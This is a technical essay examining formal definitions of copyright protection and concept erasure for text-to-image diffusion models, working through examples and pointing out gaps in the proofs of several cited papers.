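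For example, suppose a photograph in the first shard makes up 1% of $q_1$'s output and 0.01% of $q_2$'s, a photograph in the second shard has these figures reversed, and the models agree on everything else. The combined model produces each photograph about 0.0101% of the time, only 1.01 times as often as the model trained without it. A two-sided definition couldn't be satisfied with a factor this small, because any probability for the first photograph would differ from at least one of $q_1$'s and $q_2$'s by a factor of 10 or more.

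No other way of combining the two models could do much better than taking the minimum. Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that if the models are at least $\alpha$ apart in total variation, every $p$ gives some image a probability at least $1/(2(1-\alpha))$ times the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. This bound is within one bit of what the minimum achieves. If the two models have no outputs in common, no finite $k$ is possible.

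Computing this minimum over all possible images is impractical for a large image generator, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on rejection. It generates images from any model $p$, including one trained on all the data, until an image satisfies $\log_2(p/q)\le k$ for every safe model $q$. If it accepts a fraction $\nu$ of images, the resulting model is near access-free with tolerance $k+\log_2(1/\nu)$.

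Vyas and colleagues tested this in 2023 on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. They added many copies of two pictures, which together made up about 2% of the training set, and treated them as copyrighted. The model trained on everything reproduced both pictures, while each shard's model reproduced only the one in its own shard. With $k=500$, the rejection method accepted 96.5% of images. They checked 2,000 accepted images by eye and by measuring pixel differences, and found no copies of either picture.

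A tolerance of 500 bits allows a probability to increase by a factor of about $10^{150}$. The tolerance is this large partly because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute in a diffusion model, so the method compared probabilities for the entire sequence of denoising steps. The bound may still be meaningful for exact copies. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a given CIFAR-10 image with probability around $2^{-7680}$, so the chance of copying it would stay below $2^{-7000}$ even with this tolerance. But the same tolerance would give no meaningful bound for the jockey prompt.

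### When every shard contains the concept

The construction requires at least one shard that lacks the protected work. If the work appears in up to $m$ training examples, Vyas and colleagues ensure this by using $m+1$ shards. This works for a picture with a few duplicates, but 10,000 horse photographs would require 10,001 shards, which would leave each model only about 500 images from a dataset of five million.

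With two ordinary shards, each model would learn to draw horses from the photographs in its own shard. If each had a rate of 0.95 for "a horse" and they drew similar pictures, taking the minimum would leave the rate near 0.95. The combined model would be close to both shard models, but neither would be safe for horses.

Putting all the horse pictures in one shard would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that $q_1$, trained on the horse shard, produces horses at a rate of 0.95, and $q_2$ does so at the reference's rate of 0.10. Suppose also that the two models' horse pictures have the same distribution, as do their other pictures. The minimum leaves 0.10 for horses and 0.05 for everything else, so the rate after rescaling is $0.10/0.15\approx0.67$, far worse than the 0.10 from using $q_2$ alone. In practice, $q_2$'s horse-like animals would probably look different from $q_1$'s horses,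 which would lower the combined rate.

In *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023) train a separate diffusion model on each data source, or shard, and combine the models during generation. The developer can then make the system forget a source by removing its contribution. With eight shards, image quality measured by FID was within 10% of a single model's. This method would remove horses cleanly if all the horse images came from one source, but if they were spread across all eight, the developer would have to change every model.

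A more promising route for concepts is to replace the shards with one explicit safe model. *CPR* (2024) does this for private images, allowing the safe model to be a core diffusion model trained without any of them. The rejection method could do the same for horses, with the retrained reference as the safe model. On the jockey prompt, the base model produces horses at a rate of 0.60 and the reference at 0.08. If this 7.5-fold difference applied equally to every horse picture, the method at $k=1$ would reject them all and keep the jockeys and racetracks without horses. It would need 2.5 attempts per image on average. On "a horse" it would need 20, since only 5% of the base model's images would pass.

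This calculation assumes that the two models differ only in how often they draw horses. A small safe model would also differ in quality and detail, which could lead the method to reject good castles. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results with mismatched models, but only for text. It chooses each next word from a weighted geometric mean of a strong model's probabilities and those of a smaller, safe model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. A budget limits the average divergence from the safe model over the whole output. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the strong and safe models. An equivalent for concept removal would still need a reasonably good image model trained without the concept.

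### How a compliant model can still copy

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. One counterexample relies on the shard construction allowing a different tolerance for each prompt. In it, a training algorithm produces an ordinary model and also stores a table of its training works, indexed by their ideas, meaning the content that copyright leaves free, such as the subject of a picture. When a prompt matches an entry, the model returns the stored work. Otherwise it generates normally.

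Suppose the shard construction is applied to a work $c$ whose ideas are unique in the data, with those ideas as the prompt. The model whose shard contains $c$ returns it with probability 1. The other model has no matching entry and gives $c$ a tiny but positive probability. The minimum of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every output except $c$, and rescaling raises the probability of $c$ to 1. The combined model copies the work exactly, even though the prompt contains none of its protected expression.

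This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. The two models' output distributions barely overlap on this prompt, so $k_x$ is very large and the bound doesn't rule out copying. A guarantee with a separate $k_x$ for each prompt can therefore be worthless on the prompts that matter.

Cohen's other counterexample works for any fixed $k$, however small. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, which reveals nothing about any work. The model being tested answers prompt number $j$ with the $j$th bit of its training data with probability $2^k/2$. No answer is more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the safe model, so this model meets the definition. At $k=0.1$, the correct bit appears about 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the prompt 10,000 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one in 100 billion chance of getting the bit wrong. Repeating this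 for every bit recovers the entire dataset.

The definition's weakness is that it limits each generation separately. For $n$ generations taken together, the permitted factor grows to $2^{nk}$, which is $2^{1000}$ when $k=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

Both counterexamples involve models deliberately built to copy, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. There is some evidence that the protection can fail in real image generators, though. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) on text-to-image models protected by a variant of the rejection method. When the prompt was a picture's original caption, a single generation copied the picture 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.64%. Optimised prompts raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36%. The variant fixed the fraction of images to accept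 instead of fixing $k$, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen observes that no useful model can stop someone determined to copy, and instead proposes a guarantee that protects people who wouldn't have copied anything without the model's influence. The guarantee is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

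The definition treats the user as a procedure that can enter any number of prompts, draw on any outside knowledge and then produce a work. It compares two situations. In the real one, the user works with a model trained on the full dataset $D$. In the clean room for a copyrighted work $c$, the user follows the same procedure with a model trained on $D$ without $c$ or anything derived from it.

A user is $\beta$-blameless if, in the clean room for each $c$, their chance of producing something substantially similar to $c$ is at most $\beta$. The same limit applies to copyrighted works that the dataset gives no access to. A training algorithm is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if, in the real situation, every $\beta$-blameless user has probability at most $\kappa$ of copying any copyrighted work. This bound covers everything the user does, so it counts small leaks that add up over many prompts. Cohen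 proves that, under mild assumptions, the definition excludes any training algorithm that lets one fixed user, knowing only a work's ideas, copy from every possible dataset.

Differentially private training satisfies the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. For privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and a dataset that gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, the guarantee is

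$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=5$, $N=200{,}000$ and $\delta=0$, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs $\beta$ to be about $3\times10^{-9}$. (Cohen's illustration gives about $10^{-6}$, which seems to leave out the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve a $\beta$ of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, but concedes that nobody, including the user, can check this. Cohen also thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, but that one large enough to pre-train a foundation model is hopeless.

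### Replacing the work with a concept

Neither Cohen nor Vyas and colleagues apply their definitions to concepts, but much of the clean-room definition could be adapted to them. For the concept of a horse, the retrained reference model would replace the clean-room model, and "shows a horse" would replace "substantially similar to the work". A blameless user would then be someone who would rarely have obtained an image of a horse from the reference model.

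The choice of $\beta$ determines which users the guarantee covers. Suppose the only users are people who enter one of the four example prompts once and keep the result. At $\beta=0.01$, only the person asking for a castle is blameless, because the reference's rates for the other prompts are between 0.05 and 0.10. The base model never draws a horse for "a castle", so it meets the guarantee at this $\beta$ without any editing. At $\beta=0.10$, all four users are blameless, and the jockey prompt sets the erased model's smallest possible $\kappa$ at 0.45.

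The transferred definition would therefore suit a developer who wants to spare people unexpected content, such as nudity in response to an innocent request. It would be much less useful to a developer who wants to stop people from deliberately obtaining the concept, since those users are usually not blameless. Someone who asks for a horse is requesting the concept itself, whereas in copyright a person can innocently ask for a work's ideas and receive its protected expression.

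The theorem about differential privacy would no longer apply, because it relies on the clean room removing at most one training item, and a clean room for horses would remove thousands. Retraining without the full concept set would still satisfy the definition, with $\kappa=\beta$.

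## A ceiling on how often the concept appears in outputs

Most definitions in papers on concept erasure require that the concept rarely appear in the erased model's images, without comparing that model to a reference model. These definitions differ mainly in which prompts they cover.

### Never, from a named prompt

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, begin with the strictest version. Let $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ be the prompts for the unwanted concept and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ the unwanted images. The erased model $p_\theta$ must satisfy

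$$\mathrm{supp}\,(p_\theta(x\mid c))\cap\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}=\emptyset\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}.$$

The support of a distribution is the set of images the model could produce, however rarely. If "a horse" is the only target prompt, the erased model must be unable to generate a horse from it, whatever the starting noise.

No edit to the denoising network can achieve this if the sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes generation as a chain of random steps from the starting noise $z_T$ to the finished latent $z_0$. In the last step, the network's prediction sets a centre $\mu(z_1,c)$ and the sampler adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, so the finished latent has density

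$$p(z_0\mid c)=\int \mathcal{N}\big(z_0;\,\mu(z_1,c),\,\sigma_1^2 I\big)\,p(z_1\mid c)\,dz_1.$$

A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so this integral is positive for every $z_0$, whatever the network's weights. If a latent decodes to a horse, latents very close to it decode to almost the same picture, which any reasonable detector would still classify as a horse. The horse latents therefore fill a region of positive volume, and the sampler produces a latent in that region with positive probability. This holds for any prompt, including "a castle".

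That probability may be extremely small. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512-by-512 image has 16,384 numbers. If a horse appeared only when every one of them was at least five standard deviations above its mean, the probability would be about $10^{-107{,}000}$, and removal would still fail under the strict definition.

A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start, so the finished latent is a fixed function of the starting noise. The concept rate is then the probability of drawing a starting noise that leads to a horse. In principle there might be no such starting noise, so the previous argument no longer settles the matter. However, a typical deterministic step has the form

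$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t+b_t\,\tilde\epsilon(z_t,c),\qquad a_t>0.$$

Suppose the network's noise estimates stay bounded however large its input, as they do if it normalises its activations just before the output layer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then implies that every $z_{t-1}$ comes from some $z_t$. Applied to every step, this means that every horse latent comes from some starting noise, and by continuity, nearby starting noises also lead to horses. The strict form therefore fails again, though perhaps only for starting noises so extreme that nobody will draw one. A real computer has a finite number of random seeds, so a model could satisfy the definition on one machine, but a developer could confirm this only by trying every seed.

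### At most a small share, from a named prompt

In practice, Zhang and colleagues relax the condition to

$$\Pr_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}]\le\delta\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}.$$

The relaxed definition requires the concept rate to be at most $\delta$. With "a horse" as the only target prompt, the invented erased model passes if $\delta$ is at least 0.02, and the retrained reference passes if it is at least 0.10. Unlike the strict definition, the relaxed one can be tested, but supporting a small $\delta$ takes many images. Even with a perfect detector, finding no horses in 100 images shows only that the true rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

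A separate preservation requirement excludes the blank model. For every prompt in a second list, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{pres}}$, the erased model's distribution of images must stay within a divergence $\varepsilon$ of the base model's. Zhang and colleagues also give a weaker version that compares only the average features of the images. A model that always produces the same typical castle might come close to satisfying this version.

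The two lists together don't have to cover every prompt. If "a jockey at a racetrack" is on neither, the definition allows the erased model to generate anything for it.

### What the Double Projections theorem covers

The same paper proposes an editing method, Double Projections, with a proof that it preserves other concepts exactly. The proof concerns the cross-attention matrices, which turn word embeddings into keys and values. UCE replaces such a matrix $W_0$ with $W$, the best least-squares compromise between giving the target word a substitute's output and leaving the outputs for preserved words unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a preserved word overlaps with the target by at least $\lambda$, in a measure that depends on all the embeddings involved, UCE's edit changes that word's output at least $\lambda$ times as much as it changes the target's.

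Double Projections makes preservation a constraint instead. It first projects the target's embedding $c$ onto a subspace spanned by safe words, which gives the substitute $c^*$. It then looks for a change $\Delta W$ that brings the response to $c$ as close as possible to $W_0c^*$, subject to $\Delta W\,C_{\text{pres}}=0$, where the columns of $C_{\text{pres}}$ are the preserved embeddings. The solution is

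$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,x^{\top}U^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad x=U^{\top}c,$$

where the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions perpendicular to every preserved embedding.

For example, suppose embeddings have three coordinates, $W_0$ is the identity matrix, "donkey" is $(1,0,0)$ and "horse" is $(0.8,0.6,0)$. If "donkey" is both the safe word and the preserved word, the substitute for "horse" is $(0.8,0,0)$. The formula gives a $W$ that sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The response to "horse" becomes $(0.8,0,0)$, and the response to "donkey" stays $(1,0,0)$.

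The theorem states that $Wv=W_0v$ for every combination $v$ of preserved embeddings, which follows from the constraint. The formula also gives $Wc=W_0c^*$, unless the target's embedding is a combination of preserved ones. In that case $x=0$, and no change that respects the constraint can alter the response to the target. For long lists of preserved words, the method protects only the $k$ most important directions, and the theorems give bounds on the changes instead of exact equalities.

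The theorem describes how one matrix responds to one vector. It doesn't involve images, a detector or a probability. In the example, suppose that every word of the jockey prompt has an embedding along the third axis, $(0,0,1)$. The edit doesn't affect these words, so the network receives the same input as before and can still generate jockeys on horses.

Even exact preservation doesn't hold in a real model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network adds a vector for each word's position in the prompt, and that the text encoder mixes information between words. The edited matrix therefore never receives the clean embeddings that the theorem covers. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one of ten objects reduced a classifier's accuracy on the other nine by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for UCE.

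The concept rates after erasure also vary far more than the algebra suggests. Across the ten objects, the classifier recognised the target in 85.9% of images before the edit and 0.8% afterwards, the lowest average of the five methods compared. But churches still appeared in 12% of images from another model, FLUX, and a CLIP-based test detected Picasso's style in 26% of images whose prompts requested it. UCE left golf balls in 56% of images. Its released code edits only the last word of a phrase, so it redirected "ball" towards "sphere" but left "golf" unchanged. Any value of $\delta$ for these models therefore has to be estimated by counting the generated images that show the concept.

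### The average over everything people type

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, extend the goal to all prompts. Ideally, no image generated from any text would show the concept according to a binary detector. This is the empty-support condition without a list of target prompts, so it fails for the same reason. The quantity they set out to reduce is the total probability of the concept $e$,

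$$p_\theta(e)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}p(c)\,p_\theta(x_e\mid c),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the open-ended set of texts that people might enter, $p(c)$ is the share of use that goes to text $c$, and $p_\theta(x_e\mid c)$ is the concept rate for that text.

Meng and colleagues point out that most erasure methods train on a collected list of prompts, which is only a small part of $\mathcal{C}$. Lowering the terms for those prompts does not guarantee that the others will fall. In the horse example, erasure cuts the contribution of "a horse" to the sum from 0.019 to 0.0004, but cuts the jockey prompt's only from 0.006 to 0.0045. Similarly, in Meng and colleagues' experiments, the base model produced nudity in 49.1% of images from a standard set of test prompts, and fine-tuning against the single word "nudity" reduced this only to 41.9%.

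Dark Miner searches for inputs that no list would contain. It takes pictures of the concept and optimises an embedding until the model's noise predictions fit them well. It then generates an image from this embedding and uses CLIP to check whether the image contains the concept. If it does, Dark Miner fine-tunes the model to treat the embedding like the prompt "a photo", and the search starts again. For nudity, this took 48 rounds and reduced the rate to 12.1%.

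The justification for this search is that the sum can't exceed the concept rate of the worst prompt, $p_\theta(x_e\mid c^*)$. Meng and colleagues call this bound tight and argue that lowering it lowers the total. But the bound equals the total only if every prompt is as bad as the worst one. In the example, the worst rate is 0.45 and the total is 0.0057, about 79 times smaller. Lowering the bound can even raise the total. Suppose a further edit reduced the jockey rate from 0.45 to 0.10 but put a horse in 1% of castle pictures. The worst rate would fall by more than three quarters, while the total would double to

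$$0.02(0.02)+0.01(0.10)+0.02(0.04)+0.95(0.01)=0.0117.$$

A total can also be low because few people request the concept. The base model's total is 0.026, which would pass a 3% ceiling without any erasure, because 95% of requests are for castles. The erased model's total of 0.0057 still means 5,700 horses in every million images. The total is useful to a company that wants to know how many unwanted images leave its servers, but it is a much weaker measure of what a determined user can obtain.

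The total also depends on what users type, which can change. If everyone who used to type "a horse" found that it no longer worked and typed "a jockey at a racetrack" instead, the total would rise from 0.0057 to 0.0143 with no change to the model. If anyone can download the model, the developer doesn't know $p(c)$. A ceiling on the maximum over all prompts, as in the definition of Wang and colleagues, doesn't depend on which prompts users choose.

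Meng and colleagues tested Dark Miner by generating images from 100 captions that contained the word "church". Their detector found a church in 26.2% of the images, compared with 85.8% for the base model. Dark Miner's rate was the lowest among the methods they tested, but it would still exceed a 20% ceiling on the most obvious prompts, those that name the concept.

### Independence between the prompt and the image

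Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, propose a criterion with no explicit ceiling. Their method, SCORE, aims to make the output statistically independent of the concept. They define $C$ as 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and $X$ as the generated image. The criterion is

$$P(X\mid C=1)=P(X\mid C=0),$$

which is equivalent to zero mutual information, $I(C;X)=0$. Mutual information measures how much an image reveals, on average, about whether its prompt contained the concept. SCORE trains a second network to guess $C$ from the image, and trains the image generator to defeat it.

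Because $C$ describes the prompt and not the image, a model that draws the same horse for every prompt satisfies the criterion. Its images don't depend on the prompt, so the mutual information is zero, but its concept rate is 1. The blank model also satisfies the criterion. Redefining $C$ as whether the *image* shows a horse wouldn't help, because $C$ would then always be 1 for the horse model, and a constant has zero mutual information with any variable.

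The criterion also rejects models that behave sensibly. Suppose only "a horse" counts as containing the concept. In the example, 97% of the remaining requests are for castles, so 97% of the images with $C=0$ show castles. Independence then requires the model to produce a castle for "a horse" 97% of the time. The retrained reference draws horse-like animals instead, so it fails. Fu and colleagues allow some tolerance by limiting the total variation distance between the two distributions, but the reference would need a limit of at least 0.97 to pass, and the largest possible distance is 1.

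SCORE's training objective also includes a term that keeps the network's predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones during part of the denoising process. If this term preserved the neutral images exactly, it would rule out the model that always draws horses. Independence would then force the rate for "a horse" down to the base model's average over all other prompts, which is $0.007/0.98\approx0.7\%$. But the jockey prompt would count as neutral and keep its rate of 0.60.

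Fu and colleagues also claim that erasure survives combined prompts. Their theorem is that if $I(C;X)=0$, then $I(C;X\mid C')=0$ for any independent concept $C'$. They argue that $P(X\mid C,C')=P(X\mid C')$ because $C$ contributes no information, but this equality is what they need to prove. A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false. Suppose a model can produce only two pictures, and the following four kinds of prompt are equally common.

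| Prompt mentions | Picture |
|---|---|
| neither a horse nor a racetrack | castle |
| a horse only | horse |
| a racetrack only | horse |
| both | castle |

The model draws a horse for half of the prompts that mention one and half of the prompts that don't, so $I(C;X)=0$. But among prompts with no racetrack, the picture shows whether the prompt mentioned a horse, so $I(C;X\mid C')$ is one bit. The model therefore meets the criterion for perfect erasure even though it draws a horse whenever a prompt mentions a horse and no racetrack.

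The counterexample also refutes two related claims. Fu and colleagues state that erasing several concepts separately erases them jointly, because the joint mutual information can't exceed the sum of the separate values. In the counterexample, both separate values are zero, but the joint value is one bit. They also state that no choice of adversarial prompts can restore the dependence. Their proof assumes that the image depends on the prompt only through the label $C$, but a user of this model can type the horse-only prompt every time. After the theorem on combined prompts, they add that the concepts must be "disentangled". If this means that $C$ has no effect on the image once $C'$ is known, the condition assumes the conclusion.

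Fu and colleagues' experiments don't depend on these theorems. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they report that a detector found the erased concept in 0.4% of SCORE's images, compared with 1.2% for the next best method. Adversarial rephrasing succeeded 2.3% of the time. These figures measure how often the concept appears, so they are evidence about a ceiling and not about independence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual paraphrases or composite prompts may still bring back traces of a concept, which their theorems would rule out.

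### Deciding which prompts contain the concept

Both the $\delta$ ceiling and the independence criterion require someone to decide which prompts contain the concept. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a list of words for the concept. For any prompt that contains a word from the list, the images must show no identifiable evidence of the concept. For prompts with similar words, the distribution of images must stay close to the original.

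The list of prompts also affects the score when the definition uses an average. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* defines the erasure rate as one minus the average detection rate over the concept's own prompts. The hypothetical erased model scores 0.98 if the list contains only "a horse". Adding the jockey prompt with equal weight lowers its score to 0.765.

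*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds a much longer list. It arranges 79 everyday objects under 11 parent classes, such as vehicles and furniture, and combines each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. The erase set contains the target and everything below it in this hierarchy, so erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars, buses and small red metallic cars.

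Six erasure methods, including UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, mostly failed this test. After each method had erased "vehicle", a CLIP classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images from prompts for particular kinds of vehicle, compared with 96% before the edit. The figure was above 80% for every method in seven of the 11 parent classes (Saha and colleagues report eight, but their table supports seven), and ranged from 57% to 82% in the other four. But in the paper's illustrated examples, prompts that used the parent word no longer produced the concept. Those models would look successful under a definition that listed only the word "vehicle".

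Giving the method the longer list isn't enough either. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, such as "red couch" and "large couch", the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. But their hierarchy includes only kinds of a concept, so it still omits indirect prompts, such as "jockey" for "horse".

When a prompt mentions the concept alongside something else, erasure can move the concept's attributes to the other object. Saha and colleagues tested prompts for pairs of objects in which only the target had an attribute, such as a blue couch and a potted plant, where erasing the couch might turn the plant blue. CLIP found the attribute on the other object in 35% of the original model's images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%, depending on the method.

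A ceiling on the concept rate can't detect damage to the rest of an image. If the prompt "a brown horse and a castle" produces a brown castle, the horse detector finds nothing and the model passes. The model also passes a preservation test on "a castle", because its images for that prompt haven't changed. Measuring closeness to a reference model's full distribution of images would reveal the difference. Without that measure, the definition needs to specify what should remain in an image when the prompt names the concept.

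## A ceiling that holds for every possible prompt

Someone who wants a horse and gets none from "a horse" will try other prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the ceiling to every prompt. An erased model $\hat\theta$ achieves $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning of a concept $c$ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid p)}[O(x,c)=1]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every text prompt }p,$$

where $O$ is an ideal detector that returns 1 when image $x$ shows the concept. Here $\varepsilon$ is a concept rate, unlike the privacy tolerance with the same symbol.

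Because of the jockey prompt, the invented erased model fails the definition for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.45. The retrained reference fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.10, and other prompts could be worse. Given "a zebra without stripes", for example, the retrained reference might draw something that most detectors would call a horse. The definition may therefore require more than removing every horse from the training data would achieve.

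Checking every prompt is impossible. Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads up to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,408, which allows about $49{,}408^{75}\approx10^{352}$ full-length prompts. Because this number is finite, there must be a worst prompt, but tests can miss it. Finding a prompt that breaks the ceiling shows that the ceiling fails, but finding none doesn't prove that it holds. A guarantee requires a mathematical argument, perhaps about a component that inspects every prompt or every image.

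### The entanglement theorem

A blank model passes this ceiling too, so Wang and colleagues add a preservation requirement. They choose one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and write $\Phi_\theta(p)$ for that layer's output under prompt $p$, averaged over positions in the image. The erased model achieves $\gamma$-concept preservation if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|\Phi_{\hat\theta}(q)-\Phi_\theta(q)\|_2<\gamma,$$

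where $q$ is a random prompt for one of the other concepts, all equally weighted. If an edit moved the vector for "a donkey" from $(10,4)$ to $(13,8)$, that prompt would contribute 5 to the average.

Their theorem shows that strong erasure requires a large $\gamma$ when the target concept overlaps with others inside the network. The argument has four steps.

1. The activation region of a concept is the set of vectors $\Phi_\theta(p)$ for all prompts whose generated image shows the concept. The theorem enlarges each region by adding every point within a distance $\rho$ of it.
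2. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's enlarged region, by volume, that also lies in another concept's enlarged region. It is 0 if the target stands apart and 1 if other concepts cover it completely.
3. The Lipschitz assumption says that the concept rate changes by at most $L$ for each unit that the activation moves, whether the prompt changes or the model does. A prompt that always produced a horse must drop to a rate of $\varepsilon$ or less, so its activation has to move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A separate assumption says that successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some positive distance $\Delta$.
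4. Prompts for other concepts that lie in the overlap have to move as well. If they make up at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts, then

$$\gamma\ge\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $L=0.0035$, the bound is $0.81\times0.95/0.0035\approx220$ for horses and about 73 for castles. To keep $\gamma$ at 100 when erasing horses, a developer would have to accept an $\varepsilon$ of at least $1-0.0035\times100/0.81\approx0.57$.

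As a corollary, no method can achieve both $\varepsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0$ when $\kappa>0$. A sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step already rules out $\varepsilon=0$, so the bound is more interesting for small positive $\varepsilon$.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They run 50 prompts for each concept, built from shared templates, and record the activations in the middle of the network at step 25 of 50. They then count the share of horse activations that lie close to an activation from a neighbouring concept. "Close" means no further than the median distance between two horse activations. (With 50 prompts this share should be a multiple of 0.02, which 0.81 and 0.27 are not, so the published values must involve some further averaging or a different sample size.)

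### Gaps in the proof

The proof assumes that the base model always draws a horse for every prompt in the horse region, but a prompt enters the region when one sampled image shows a horse. "A jockey at a racetrack", with a base rate of 0.60, could easily enter. Reducing its rate to 0.05 requires a movement of only $0.55/L\approx157$, compared with $0.95/L\approx271$ for a prompt that always produces horses. "A donkey", with a base rate of 0.05, might enter by chance, but it already meets the ceiling and doesn't have to move.

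A more serious problem concerns prompts near the horse region but outside it. Wang and colleagues extend the minimum movement to these prompts "by continuity of the displacement field", but continuity only rules out sudden jumps, so the movement can still shrink to zero within the distance $\rho$.

A small counterexample shows that this matters. Suppose an activation is a single number. In the base model, horse prompts have activation 0 and always produce horses, while donkey prompts have activation 10 and never do. The Lipschitz assumption holds with $L=0.1$. With $\rho=20$, the enlarged horse region runs from −20 to 20 and the enlarged donkey region from −10 to 30. They share 30 of the horse region's 40 units, so $\kappa=0.75$. Suppose an edit moves the horse prompts to activation 10, where the model draws donkeys, and leaves the donkey prompts alone. Both assumptions hold, and every donkey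 prompt lies in the overlap. By the theorem, donkey prompts must move by at least $0.75/0.1=7.5$ on average, but they don't move at all. The edit erases horses perfectly with no collateral movement, which the corollary rules out.

The theorem must therefore also assume that an edit can't treat two prompts with similar activations very differently. This may be roughly true of many real edits. When Wang and colleagues erased horses with TRUST, a method that fine-tunes selected parts of the network, activations moved by an average of 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for related animals, and 3.1 for castles and cars. But observations of particular methods don't rule out a more selective one.

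The final step also assumes that a share of volume can be converted into a share of prompts. According to the appendix, which states this assumption explicitly, it holds if prompts are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region. However, $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, while the proof needs the share of *other* concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. The experiments use 65 concepts, of which seven count as neighbours of "horse". If every prompt for those seven lay in the overlap and no prompts for the remaining concepts did, the share the proof needs would be only $7/64\approx11\%$. The lower bound on $\gamma$ would then be about 30 instead of 220.

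A weaker bound does follow from the Lipschitz assumption alone. The ceiling applies to every prompt, so a prompt $q$ for another concept, with a base rate of $g(q)$, must move by at least $(g(q)-\varepsilon)/L$ whenever $g(q)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Suppose the other prompts are the jockey, the donkey and the castle, equally weighted. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the average movement must be at least

$$\frac{(0.60-0.05)+0+0}{3L}\approx\frac{0.18}{L},$$

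or about 52 at $L=0.0035$. This argument needs no regions or volumes. But all the required movement comes from the jockey prompt, where removing the horse is exactly what the developer wants. The definition of $\gamma$-preservation counts that change as damage.

### Where the constant comes from

Calculating the bound requires a value for $L$. Wang and colleagues measured it once by comparing pairs of prompts in the base model, replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle", or changing the scene. Across hundreds of pairs, the change in concept rate never exceeded 0.174 times the distance between the activations. However, the proof compares the same prompt in two models, which this measurement didn't test.

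The assumption is most likely to fail in that comparison, because an edit can change images without moving the chosen layer's activations. SEOT, a method that alters the text embedding during generation, produced no measurable movement at one of the layers Wang and colleagues examined. Yet after SEOT erased "castle", their classifier found castles in only 2% of images from prompts that named them. No reasonable value of $L$ for that layer could account for such a large change in the images.

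Wang and colleagues obtained the value of about 0.0035 differently. They measured how far erasure moved the activations of neighbouring concepts, inserted that distance into the bound and solved for $L$. For STEREO, this gave values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 across five targets. Putting such a value back into the formula returns roughly the original measurement, so the agreement between the bound of 220 for horses and STEREO's measured movement of 233 is only a consistency check.

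The calculation's one real finding is that STEREO's movement was roughly proportional to $\kappa$. The movement was 76 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. But the animals' coefficients all lie between 0.77 and 0.89, so the evidence is a cluster of similar targets and one outlier. The coefficients also come from a different layer than the movements. At the layer where Wang and colleagues measured movement, $\kappa$ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, although STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's. With that layer's coefficients, $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050 and is no longer nearly constant.

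Other methods also contradict a shared value of $L$. After AdvUnlearn erased cats, the classifier found none in images from named or indirect prompts. With $\varepsilon$ near zero and $L=0.0035$, the bound requires a movement of about 220, but Wang and colleagues measured 110.5, so $L$ would have to be at least 0.0070 for AdvUnlearn. The Lipschitz assumption allows the constant to depend on the erased model, but each method then has its own bound, and the theorem doesn't establish a single trade-off curve for all methods.

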